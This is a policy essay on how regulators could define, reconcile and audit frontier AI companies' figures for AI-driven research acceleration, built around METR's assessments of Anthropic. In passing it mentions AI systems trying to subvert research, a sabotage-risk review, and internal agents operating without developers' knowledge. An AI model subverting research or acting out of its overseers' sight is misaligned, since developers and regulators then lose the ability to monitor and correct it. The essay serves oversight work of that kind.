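The output is the most basic of these. Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, which could mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a precise definition, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour, at full productivity and without burning out. Redwood thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. An employee who had only finished four times as many coding tasks might have reported the same figure.

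A definition based on measuring the models instead of the staff would still have to specify which measure to use. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four capability measures by fitting different curves to past results and checking which best predicted results it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures but not in the fourth.

A measure of acceleration based on coding alone could overstate how fast models are improving at research, because a large part of research is choosing what to test next. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its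 staff found none of them useful.

### One baseline for several companies

A common baseline can treat companies unequally if each sped up once but at different times. In a comment on METR's findings, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

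Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each gained 10 points a year before speeding up and 20 points a year afterwards, but OpenAI sped up in September 2024 and Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's acceleration is 2 when measured against METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI's is only 1.2, because it spent 13 of those 19 months at its faster pace, which raises its baseline average to 16.8 points a year. Both companies would report 2 if the baseline ended before 2024.

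The earlier baseline seems fairer but has less data. Anthropic released its first Claude model only in March 2023, so its slope before 2024 would depend on very few models. A regulator could require a figure for each baseline, which is clumsy but would show whether a company sped up recently or two years ago.

A regulator must also decide whether to measure each company or the industry as a whole, because the industry total can accelerate even when no individual company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

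### Dates and unreleased models

The length and end date of the measurement period can change the result as much as the baseline does. If a company doubled its pace in October 2025, a 12-month period ending in April 2026 gives an acceleration of 1.5, because half of the period came before the change. A six-month period ending on the same day gives 2. Shorter periods show changes sooner but are less reliable because they contain fewer models.

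The definition also needs to specify which date to use for each model. Suppose a company finishes two models 12 months apart, and the later one scores 20 points higher. It releases the earlier model after one month but holds the later one back for six months of safety work. The releases are then 17 months apart, and the company seems to have gained only about 14 points a year instead of 20. A definition that used release dates would therefore make a company look slower just because it had become more cautious.

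Dating models by when staff start to use them avoids this problem, but it means including unreleased models. A regulator would have to say which ones count, since a laboratory trains many experimental models that its staff never use. It could borrow wording from SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". That wording fits because a model in extensive internal use could be speeding up research.

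### AI's share, and forecasts

No formula is likely to settle how much of a speed-up is due to AI. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic is just getting, a year later, the speed-up OpenAI got in 2024 from training reasoning models at scale. If so, AI's help with research might explain much less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

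A definition can avoid this dispute by separating the pace of improvement from its cause. The company would report how much faster its models are improving and, separately, its estimate of how much of the speedup is due to AI, labelled as a judgement. A reader who disagreed about the cause could still use the measured pace.

Counting an expected doubling makes sense for an early warning like Anthropic's threshold, but not for a figure that outsiders are supposed to compare. A company that reports an expected pace should state the number, the period it applies to and the date it made the forecast, so that anyone can check the forecast against later models.

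### Three candidates

Regulators could define acceleration by the slope of a capability index, a two-times threshold like Anthropic's, or a set of indicators of how a company does its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 such indicators, including how researchers spend their time, how much computing power goes to the company's own AI agents, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.

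| What a definition must fix | Capability-index slope | Two-times threshold | Research indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output measured | Scores on many benchmarks | Overall capability, by a method the company chooses | Spending, staff time, computing use and others |
| Baseline | Any fixed period | The fastest earlier pace without much AI help, and the pace expected without it | None, but companies can compare years |
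| Date | The dates of the models tested | Whenever the company decides it has met the threshold | Any regular reporting period |
| Unreleased models | Only if the company tests them and shares the scores | Included, even if they don't exist yet | Their use in research shows up in most indicators |
| AI's share | Not measured | Must plausibly be substantial | Indirect evidence only |
| Observed or expected | Observed | Either | Observed |

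The two-times threshold depends most on the company's judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could adopt identical wording and still use different indexes, make different assumptions about what would have happened without AI, and make different forecasts. A yes-or-no answer also hides how close a company is to the threshold, as Anthropic's public statement in August did.

With a threshold, a company does at least know when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. A common measure would let regulators apply one threshold to every company, but they would still have to decide where to set it.

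### Research indicators

Some of the 14 indicators come from records that companies already keep. One is computing's share of R&D spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Chan and colleagues consider it easy to calculate and suggest that tax definitions of R&D could help make it comparable between companies.

The percentage can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends $7 billion on computing and $3 billion on everything else, computing's share is 70%. If the price of computing rises 20% and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 74%, although AI is doing no more of the research. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts could have this effect. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so its computing costs aren't fully comparable to a rival's rental bills.

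A more direct indicator is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If this efficiency normally triples in a year, a ninefold gain in one year equals two years of normal progress. Chan and colleagues caution that the indicator doesn't distinguish between gains from better algorithms, better data and larger training runs. It also measures how little computing power a company needs to reach an old level of performance, not whether it can reach a higher one.

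The gain can also depend on the scale of the experiment. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times as much computing power. Two companies with the same algorithms could therefore report different gains if they ran the comparison at different scales.

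Even perfect indicators might not track acceleration. If AI did most research tasks but progress was still limited by how fast people could choose the direction, the indicators would be high but the pace unchanged. If AI later learned to choose the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically with little change in the indicators.

### What the three companies could calculate alike

The best candidate for a common calculation at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is the slope of an index based on public models, which outsiders can test without the companies' help. To include unreleased models, each company would have to run the same tests with the same settings and share the scores. This is technically possible, but the companies' existing indexes are unsuitable because Anthropic's relies largely on its own internal benchmarks, and Google's finding of "no significant speed-up" also came from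 an internal index.

The results would still be rough for a company with few models. Suppose a company's best score rises from 150 to 165 in a year, and each score could be off by two points either way. The true gain is then anywhere from 11 to 19 points. If the baseline is exactly 15 points a year, the acceleration is between 0.7 and 1.3, so the company's progress could be slowing down or speeding up. Any required figure should therefore come with a range.

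The companies could calculate computing's share of R&D spending in roughly the same way, once regulators had decided how to price computing and whose work counts as AI research. Chan and colleagues exclude staff who build products on existing models. That distinction is probably easier to make at Anthropic than at Google, where AI research feeds into search, advertising and many other products. Staff time and computing use would be harder to compare, because companies organise research differently and may classify the same activity in different ways.

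### If the tests become too easy

Critics can object that the benchmarks in any official index will soon be too easy. Small errors in scores can distort estimates of ability well before models reach 100%. Epoch AI's index uses an S-shaped curve, on which going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark implies the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%. On a 100-question test, the difference between 98% and 99% is one correct answer, and one mistake in the answer key could produce it.

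Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem when shops stop selling a product. They can price the old product and its replacement over the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. An index based on item response theory can add harder tests in the same way, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones. Each time the tests changed, the regulator would need to publish recalculated scores for earlier models, so that readers did not mistake the effect of new tests for a change in the pace of progress.

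This doesn't help with work that is hard to score. People had to judge the quality of the evaluations that METR's models designed, and such judgements are slow, expensive and open to dispute. For now, an official index would have to be limited to well-specified tasks, and its name should make that clear.

As another safeguard, Fithian suggests reading time horizons together with charts that show whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Similar charts for an index would show when its recent slope depended on only a few tests.

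### If companies game the measure

People tend to game a measure once something important depends on it. A company could raise its figure by training its models for the official tests, or lower it by testing them with poor supporting software or too little computing time, since results depend heavily on the setup. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

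Regulators can make both kinds of gaming harder by keeping test questions secret and fixing the test settings. Requiring companies to report the same figure in every document would also help. The theory of speakers with two audiences shows that the pressures from investors and safety reviewers won't always cancel out, but a company could no longer tailor its figure to each audience.

Companies could also shift to gaming labels, as they seem to have done with special items after the SEC regulated adjusted earnings. If a rule covered models in "extensive internal use", a company might call its best model experimental for a few more months. Regulators would have to define "extensive internal use" as carefully as the index.

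### If the standard comes too early

Anthropic's threshold shows the danger of writing a measure into law too soon. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues quoted it as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. By July, Anthropic had replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with one based on the fastest pace it had sustained without much help from AI. A state that had copied the March wording into law would now be applying a different test from Anthropic's.

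Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and the methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled. In her view, safety standards can't develop while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgement.

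Her argument is about the risk of losing control, which is harder to measure than test scores. It supports publishing evidence early more than delaying a definition of acceleration. Delaying a definition also causes problems, as the many versions of operating profit reported under international accounting rules showed.

Regulators can reduce the danger by putting the measure in a rule they can revise, rather than in a statute, and having it expire on a set date unless they renew it. They could also make companies keep the raw test results behind every figure. If a better measure was developed, the companies could recalculate the old figures and preserve the trend.

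### If companies publish a second figure

An official measure would not stop a company from emphasizing a more flattering one. Like the shale drillers with their two measures of oil, an AI company could put an acceleration of 1.4 in an official report and an eightfold rise in code output in its presentations.

A rule could require companies to show the official figure at least as prominently as any other measure of acceleration they give. Banning other figures would be a poor solution, because they can contain information that an index leaves out, such as how well Anthropic's Model 2 could substitute for the company's researchers. The research on adjusted earnings also suggests that companies' own figures are informative on average.

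### A core measure with freedom to add others

The mildest rule would let each company choose its own measure but require it to state all six choices beside every figure. This would need no agreement on tests and could begin almost immediately. It would also prevent some simple misunderstandings. For example, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic assessment, said the baseline was the previous 12 months, but METR had used a 19-month period. Under this rule, though, readers still could not compare a figure from Anthropic with one from Google.

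A required core measure would fix that. Each company would divide the index points it gained in the past 12 months by its yearly gain in the baseline period, and report the result with a range. The calculation would cover models in extensive internal use and would not estimate AI's share. Companies could add other measures, estimates of AI's share and forecasts if they labelled them as such.

The main danger is that an official number would look more certain than it is. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis. A regulator that chose one method would end the disagreement between published figures without showing which was closest to the truth. The reported range should therefore include results from other reasonable methods, not just the scatter in the data under the official method.

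Companies could also object that publishing the figure would help their rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive indicators confidentially and publish industry-wide totals. But with only three companies, each could subtract its own number from the total to learn the sum of the other two. A ratio reveals less about methods than a breakdown of computing use would, and Anthropic has already published several such ratios voluntarily. It is therefore reasonable to publish each company's core measure and keep the more revealing indicators confidential.

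New York's new office could try this under its existing powers once the RAISE Act takes effect. It would first need to collect test scores, because calculating an acceleration requires comparable results from both the baseline period and the past year. Outsiders can still test older public models if the companies keep them available, but testing older internal models would depend on the companies having saved them.

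## Requiring companies to reconcile their figures

Even with a core measure, AI companies would keep using other figures and telling different readers different things. A reconciliation rule would make them explain the differences. It could require a standard reconciliation, which explains how a company's chosen figure differs from a common one, as Regulation G does for adjusted profit. It could also require a cross-audience reconciliation, which explains how what a company told one group differs from what it told another.

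### From a chosen figure to a standard one

Suppose a regulator chose the overall rate of AI progress as the standard, and Anthropic had to reconcile its eightfold rise in code per engineer with it. The adjustments that Kwa discusses, together with the example of a baseline year in Anthropic's safety policy, are enough for a rough attempt:

| Line | Result | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
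| Code merged per engineer | 8× | Anthropic's count |
| Divide by 1.83, because AI writes longer code | 4.4× | A trial with ten developers |
| Take the square root to get researcher speed | 2.1× | Assumes coding once took half of research time |
| Raise to the power 0.55 to get the speed of algorithmic research | 1.5× | One researcher's estimate |
| Combine with compute that grows no faster than before | 1.25× | Anthropic's example of a baseline year |

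An accountant can trace every line of an earnings reconciliation to the company's books. In this reconciliation, only the eightfold rise is a count. The other lines rest on estimates and assumptions, and an error in any of them affects the final figure. If AI code is no wordier but AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, Kwa puts the researcher speed-up at 2.3 to 2.7, and the final figure becomes about 1.3× to 1.4×.

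A useful rule would therefore require companies to replace these assumptions with their own data where they can. Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle whether new code is equivalent to old code. For example, the company could compare how many lines its engineers merged for similar tasks in 2024 and 2026. The value of extra experiments is harder to determine. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

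### From "less than 2" to "threshold met"

A cross-audience reconciliation doesn't need a standard figure, because it compares a company's statements with each other. On August 14, Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of 2. On November 10, it told investors that it had met its threshold, which requires a doubling. This is how far public evidence goes towards explaining the change:

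| Line | Risk report, August 14 | Investor filing, November 10 | Can public evidence fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the acceleration | Below 2 in public; just below 2, but plausibly above it, in private | No figure | Partly. METR published its 1.97 calculation on November 5 |
| Definition of the threshold | Policy version 3.4 | No newer version listed | Yes. The definition seems not to have changed |
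| Data date | July 15 | Not stated | Partly. METR's estimate runs to October |
| One model or whole company | Whole company | Whole company, including future models | Yes |
| Observed or expected pace | Observed, from leading indicators | Expected from future models, plus the overall rate of progress | No. Anthropic has not published its forecasts |
| Attribution | AI a key factor in the recent trend | Substantial AI contribution at least plausible, as the policy requires | Partly. METR guesses 80%; Anthropic gives no share |

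The line on definitions addresses the obvious suspicion that Anthropic met the threshold by changing it. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect a week before the August report's data date. When Zinner checked the policy page on November 12, its latest dated entry was the August report.

New data could easily have raised the acceleration from 1.97 to 2, an increase of only 1.5%. METR's October estimate of 1.9 comes from test scores, while the 1.97 comes from a leading indicator, so the difference between them doesn't show whether acceleration fell.

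Anthropic would also have to say whether the "2" measures the same thing in both statements. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The threshold also uses a second baseline, the fastest earlier pace without much help from AI.

Attribution probably explains little of the change, because the policy sets a loose standard for it and Anthropic already considered AI a key factor in August.

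That leaves the switch from observed to expected progress as the most likely explanation, and it is the item that outsiders can't check. The Anthropic policy in force by August already covered a doubling that the company would "observe or expect". If Anthropic expected one in August, it may have met the threshold three months before it told investors so. If it did not, its forecast changed between August and November. A reconciliation would have to state what the company expected on both dates.

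### What readers would have learned, and when

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic or METR disclosed | What a reconciliation would have added |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | To the public: acceleration was below 2 | The company's central estimate was just below 2, and the true figure was plausibly higher |
| October 26 | To investors: Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | It had already estimated an acceleration of nearly 2 |
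| November 5 | METR's 1.97 calculation | Little, because readers would have known since August that the figure was close to 2 |
| November 9 | In a system card: Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold | Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it might "imminently" do so |
| November 10 | To investors: threshold met | Whether new data, a new forecast or both had changed the conclusion |

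The biggest gain would have come in August, when readers would have learned how close Anthropic thought it was, about 12 weeks before they did. They found out because METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had both versions of its report from the start and could have listed the differences itself with almost no effort.

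The gain in November depends on how much the company discloses. If its reconciliation said only "our expectations changed", readers would know where to look but could not judge the forecast.

### Prominence, changed methods and restatement

A company could comply with a reconciliation rule and still put the result in an appendix, so the rule should also cover prominence. If a company reports that one model has not met a threshold, it should state just as prominently where the company as a whole stands against that threshold. The November 9 system card would have needed only one more sentence, next to the finding on Mythos 5.2.

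Companies should also announce when they change a method. Anthropic mostly does this already. It published five versions of its safety policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and lists them in a changelog. Its August risk report has separate sections on the updated acceleration threshold, the dates reports cover and the scope of redactions. When Anthropic clarified in April that "doubling" referred to capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, it explained that readers had pointed out the ambiguity.

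Readers can't tell from an announcement how much of a changed result comes from the new method. Suppose better algorithms and more compute together give a company a 100-fold "effective scaleup" in a year. That is 1.3 years of progress against the baseline in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, about 35× a year, and 2.1 years against the 9× in its current example. (Because the gains multiply, the number of years is log 100 divided by the log of the baseline.) The same research more than doubles the rate of progress under the 9× baseline but not under the 35× one. A company that changes its baseline should restate its earlier figures and, for at least one reporting period, give the new figure under both methods.

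Reporting both would also address a concern of Mowshowitz, who expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The developer could still change the threshold, but readers would see that the model had crossed the old one.

Anthropic has revised safety conclusions before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company disclosed that the filters had been off for those exchanges, and downgraded its February verdict. METR offers a good model for corrections. It kept its original review of the February report beside the updated one and described the differences in an appendix. If a company silently replaces an old document, it is harder to see that its account has changed.

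### A deadline and a signature

The 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a changed safety framework would be too long, because readers of Anthropic's safety documents could have waited until December 10 for news that the company gave investors on November 10. A better model is the SEC's Form 8-K, on which listed companies report certain important events, usually within four business days. Under that deadline, Anthropic would have had until November 17 to post its determination on its policy page. Zinner's search on November 12 would still have found nothing, but the company would not yet have been late.

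The deadline should also apply when a finding appears first in a safety report. Crossing an AI safety threshold is not on the SEC's list of events for Form 8-K, so a listed company could wait until its next quarterly report to mention the finding in an SEC filing.

One named officer should sign to confirm that the two sets of documents are consistent. Otherwise the lawyers can check the prospectus and the safety team can check the risk report without anyone comparing them. The chief executive is the natural choice because federal law already requires a company's chief executive to sign its registration statement, and Anthropic's policy gives its chief executive a say in whether to go ahead with a model.

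Having the Responsible Scaling Officer also sign the prospectus would be riskier. Investors can sue everyone who signs a misleading registration statement, and an officer facing that liability might write risk reports the way lawyers write prospectuses. It would be safer for the officer to confirm the reconciliation to the board and for the chief executive to sign it publicly.

### Regulation FD as a model

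American securities law already has a rule against telling one audience more than another. The SEC adopted Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) in 2000 because some companies were giving important news to favoured analysts and large investors first. If a company intentionally gives such people material information that isn't public, it must publish that information at the same time. If an executive discloses it by accident, the company must publish it within 24 hours of a senior official realising what happened or before the next day's trading starts, whichever is later.

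In 2022, AT&T paid $6.25 million, the largest penalty so far, to settle SEC charges that its executives had privately given analysts at about 20 firms details of its smartphone sales. The SEC alleged that the executives wanted the analysts to lower their forecasts so that AT&T would not fall short of them.

Regulation FD doesn't cover what an AI company tells its safety reviewers, for several reasons:

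- It applies only when the company tells certain people, mainly brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who are likely to trade on the news. METR is none of these.
- It exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, as safety reviewers normally must.
- It applies only to companies with publicly registered securities, and Anthropic had none when it gave METR the private version of its August report.

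Regulation FD also wouldn't have helped readers of Anthropic's safety documents in November. The November 10 filing was public, so Anthropic had not favoured any investor. The regulation protects people who trade shares from others who know more, but it doesn't require a company to disclose a risk where the public looks for it.

A version for AI safety could keep prompt disclosure but change the trigger. A company that gave two audiences materially different conclusions about its acceleration would have to publish the difference and the reason for it within four business days. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed a Regulation FD case against the software company Siebel Systems, criticising the SEC for examining an executive's private remarks too closely for small differences from public ones. A rule on acceleration would also need to allow small differences in wording, such as "significantly"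 in one document and "substantially" in another, so that companies don't spend their time reconciling them.

### Consistent figures can still be wrong

Reconciling the figures a company gives to different audiences would not reveal that it had exaggerated or understated its acceleration equally to all of them. The standard figure for earnings limits this problem, but acceleration has no standard figure.

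This is a good reason not to treat consistency as evidence of accuracy, but it hardly justifies delaying the rule. Anthropic's public and private reports differed in August, and the company could have explained why before anyone agreed on the true figure. Standard reconciliations can wait until regulators choose a core measure. Until then, companies could reconcile each new figure with their own previous one.

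### Trade secrets and a confidential version

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals, and some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it, according to METR. A company might reasonably fear that a reconciliation would also help its rivals.

A rival would learn almost nothing useful from most lines of a reconciliation, such as the date of the data, whether a claim covers one model or the whole company, and whether the pace is observed or expected. The forecasts are more sensitive because they may reveal when a company expects its next big improvement and where it will come from. METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company could likewise mark each line it withholds and say whether its conclusion depends on that line.

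The company would then file the complete version confidentially with a regulator. California already has a channel for this in its confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting METR's report. He wants Congress to see the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A regular confidential filing would give the government the same information without a political fight each time.

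A confidential filing has two drawbacks. The regulator needs staff who can judge a forecast of AI progress, and the SEC was not set up for that. The state offices that receive safety filings may be better able to judge one, but they don't review prospectuses, so the company should send the same document to both. A company also can't use confidentiality to keep material facts from investors. If Anthropic's forecast was important enough to affect its share price, the prospectus would have to include the substance of that forecast even if the company also filed it privately.

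### Vague wording

Lawyers might respond to the rule by removing numbers. If a company tells everyone that AI is "meaningfully accelerating" its research, there is little to reconcile. Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can write at great length about risk without giving an estimate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to anyone else, and calls for a second prospectus that covers them. That could help the public, but unless the company had to reconcile the two documents, it could give a different account in each.

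A form with fixed fields would make vagueness easier to spot. For every claim about acceleration, the company would state the date of its data, the subject, whether the pace is observed or expected, and whether it has given a numerical estimate to anyone else. On October 26, Anthropic would have had to disclose that it had given such an estimate. It could still have used general language in its risk factors, but investors would have known that a number existed and could have asked for it.

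The SEC could also reduce the legal risk of giving numbers by letting companies furnish a reconciliation instead of filing it, as they do with earnings press releases. Lawyers would then have less reason to cut the figures. But investors would find it harder to sue over a careless reconciliation, so the lighter treatment should not extend to the prospectus.

### Saying less to everyone

The most serious risk is that companies will tell their reviewers less. Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily and could decline individual requests, as Brinsa notes. If every private remark could lead to a public disclosure, the company might stop making them or stop collecting the evidence behind them. For example, the 12× speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal emoji polls on Slack. A company that had to reconcile such a figure with its published acceleration would probably stop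 running the polls.

Companies' reactions to Regulation FD give some idea of how large this effect might be. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published many more forward-looking statements about earnings after the rule took effect, although critics had predicted that they would disclose less. But *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) found that small companies lost analyst coverage and had to pay more to raise money. The effect was stronger for companies with complex information to communicate, which suggests that public statements did not fully replace private conversations.

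AI companies are mostly large, but their information is extremely complex. They can also stop disclosing more easily than the companies in those studies, which had to keep publishing quarterly results, because outside their legal filings they choose how much to say about acceleration. The encouraging result from 2003 may therefore not apply to them.

Regulators can limit the damage by applying the duty only to conclusions. If a company gave a reviewer its own central estimate, or its judgement on whether it had met a threshold, it would have to reconcile that conclusion with its public statements. Raw data, staff polls and interviews would stay private. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its August view that it might have exceeded 2, but not the evidence behind it.

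Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November, which suggests that the company can accept this kind of disclosure, at least after a delay. A company with more to hide might refuse to let reviewers in, and a reconciliation rule alone would reward that refusal, since the company would have only one account and nothing to reconcile it with. The rule therefore needs a minimum that every large developer must report, whether or not it invites reviewers. California and New York could add the core measure to the summaries of internal-use risk that their laws require, so that even a company that said nothing elsewhere would have to report it.

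## Requiring outside assurance

A reconciliation rule would make a company explain why its figures differ, but the company would still write the explanation, so someone from outside would need to check it against the evidence. METR did something close to this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They put in about 28 person-weeks and held about 15 interviews. According to METR's list of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw test scores, training data, forecasts, how much computing power Anthropic used in each main stage of training, and the company's analyses of its own speed-up. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, and that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

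METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an unwelcome answer. But when a client cancels part of a financial audit, the auditor has to consider qualifying its opinion or refusing to give one, whereas METR could only tell readers what had happened.

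### Who decided what readers could see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but without most of the evidence it had found most informative.

On December 4, Anthropic refused a British House of Commons committee's request for the full report, repeating that the redacted material could help other developers speed up. In its letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and describes this as a trade-off it is still assessing. Sam McCandlish had made the same concession in November, when METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

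Some of the redactions were probably justified. A rival could use an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving to judge how much there is to gain from a line of research. But Anthropic decided what to redact from its own assessment, and METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

Anthropic had used a better arrangement a year earlier, for a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. It gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to judge the redactions publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the company. METR found the redactions justified on balance but recommended that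 Anthropic summarise some of the missing information, and Anthropic did. However, those redactions were small, which made them easy to agree on.

Companies can also withhold evidence without marking a redaction. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR saw some of that evidence but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. An assurer who checks only marked redactions would miss omissions such as the doubt that Anthropic left out of its public report in August.

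### The terms of METR's other reviews

METR worked under several different agreements in 2026, and some gave the company much more control.

On October 20, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August report, the section on models that might pursue their own goals in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, and they call their work relatively lightweight.

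METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in the model's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

An earlier pilot was more independent. In February and March, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate without their developers' knowledge. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information, and any could have left without a public announcement.

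| METR's work (2026) | What METR had to go on | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | Internal models with their reasoning visible, and non-public information on monitoring and the pace of progress | Could redact its own information or leave silently |
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit the summary |
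| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |

A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that companies allow to be published. Similarly, doctors saw mainly the antidepressant trials that worked. Letting companies leave silently has the same effect. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and withdrawn after a bad result, the public would not know.

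An assessor may also soften its criticism to keep its access. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which investors and regulators would want. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they were wrong, but readers can allow for these pressures only because METR disclosed them.

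### Limited and reasonable assurance

None of these reviews is assurance in the accountant's sense. International standards for assurance on matters other than historical financial information require the accountant to judge a subject against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The accountant then gives a conclusion at one of two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant studies how the company produces its figures, tests its controls, inspects original records and repeats calculations. This is meant to make the risk of missing a serious error acceptably low, though never zero. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for unusual figures, and investigates further only if something looks wrong. Auditors already give listed American companies limited assurance on their quarterly accounts and reasonable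 assurance on their annual ones.

An assurer's chance of finding errors depends heavily on how many scores it checks. Suppose 5% of the test scores in a company's records are wrong. An assurer who compares 20 randomly chosen scores with the original logs has a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). With 59 scores, the chance is 95%. The recent slope of a capability index can depend on two or three models, so it would make sense to check every result for those models and sample the rest at random.

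Assurers also have to decide how large an error must be to matter. A common rule of thumb for company accounts is 5% of profit before tax. A 5% margin around METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.87 to 2.07, so an assurer could approve the figure without being able to say whether Anthropic had passed its threshold of 2. When a company is close to a threshold, the assurer would need to use a much tighter margin or state that it can't tell from the evidence which side the company is on.

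A more modest option is agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports what each one found, without an overall conclusion. This works even when nobody has agreed on criteria, so companies could start with it now.

### What an assurer could attest to

An assurer could vouch for an acceleration figure at several points in its production:

| Subject | What the assurer would do | What it could offer today |
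|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare scores and dates with original logs, and look for models the company left out | Reasonable assurance |
| Calculation | Repeat it using the company's stated method | Reasonable assurance |
| Consistency | Compare what the company told investors, reviewers and the public | Reasonable assurance, if it sees every version |
| Conclusion | Judge whether research really has sped up that much, and whether AI is the cause | An expert opinion with a range |

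Checking the calculation is easiest. METR has in effect done it already, by deriving the 1.97 from figures in the private report.

Consistency checks would have been the most useful form of assurance in 2026, and they require little knowledge of AI. An accountant who read both versions of the August report would have found within an afternoon that one left out doubt expressed in the other. Financial auditors already do similar work, because they must read the rest of a company's annual report and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts they have audited.

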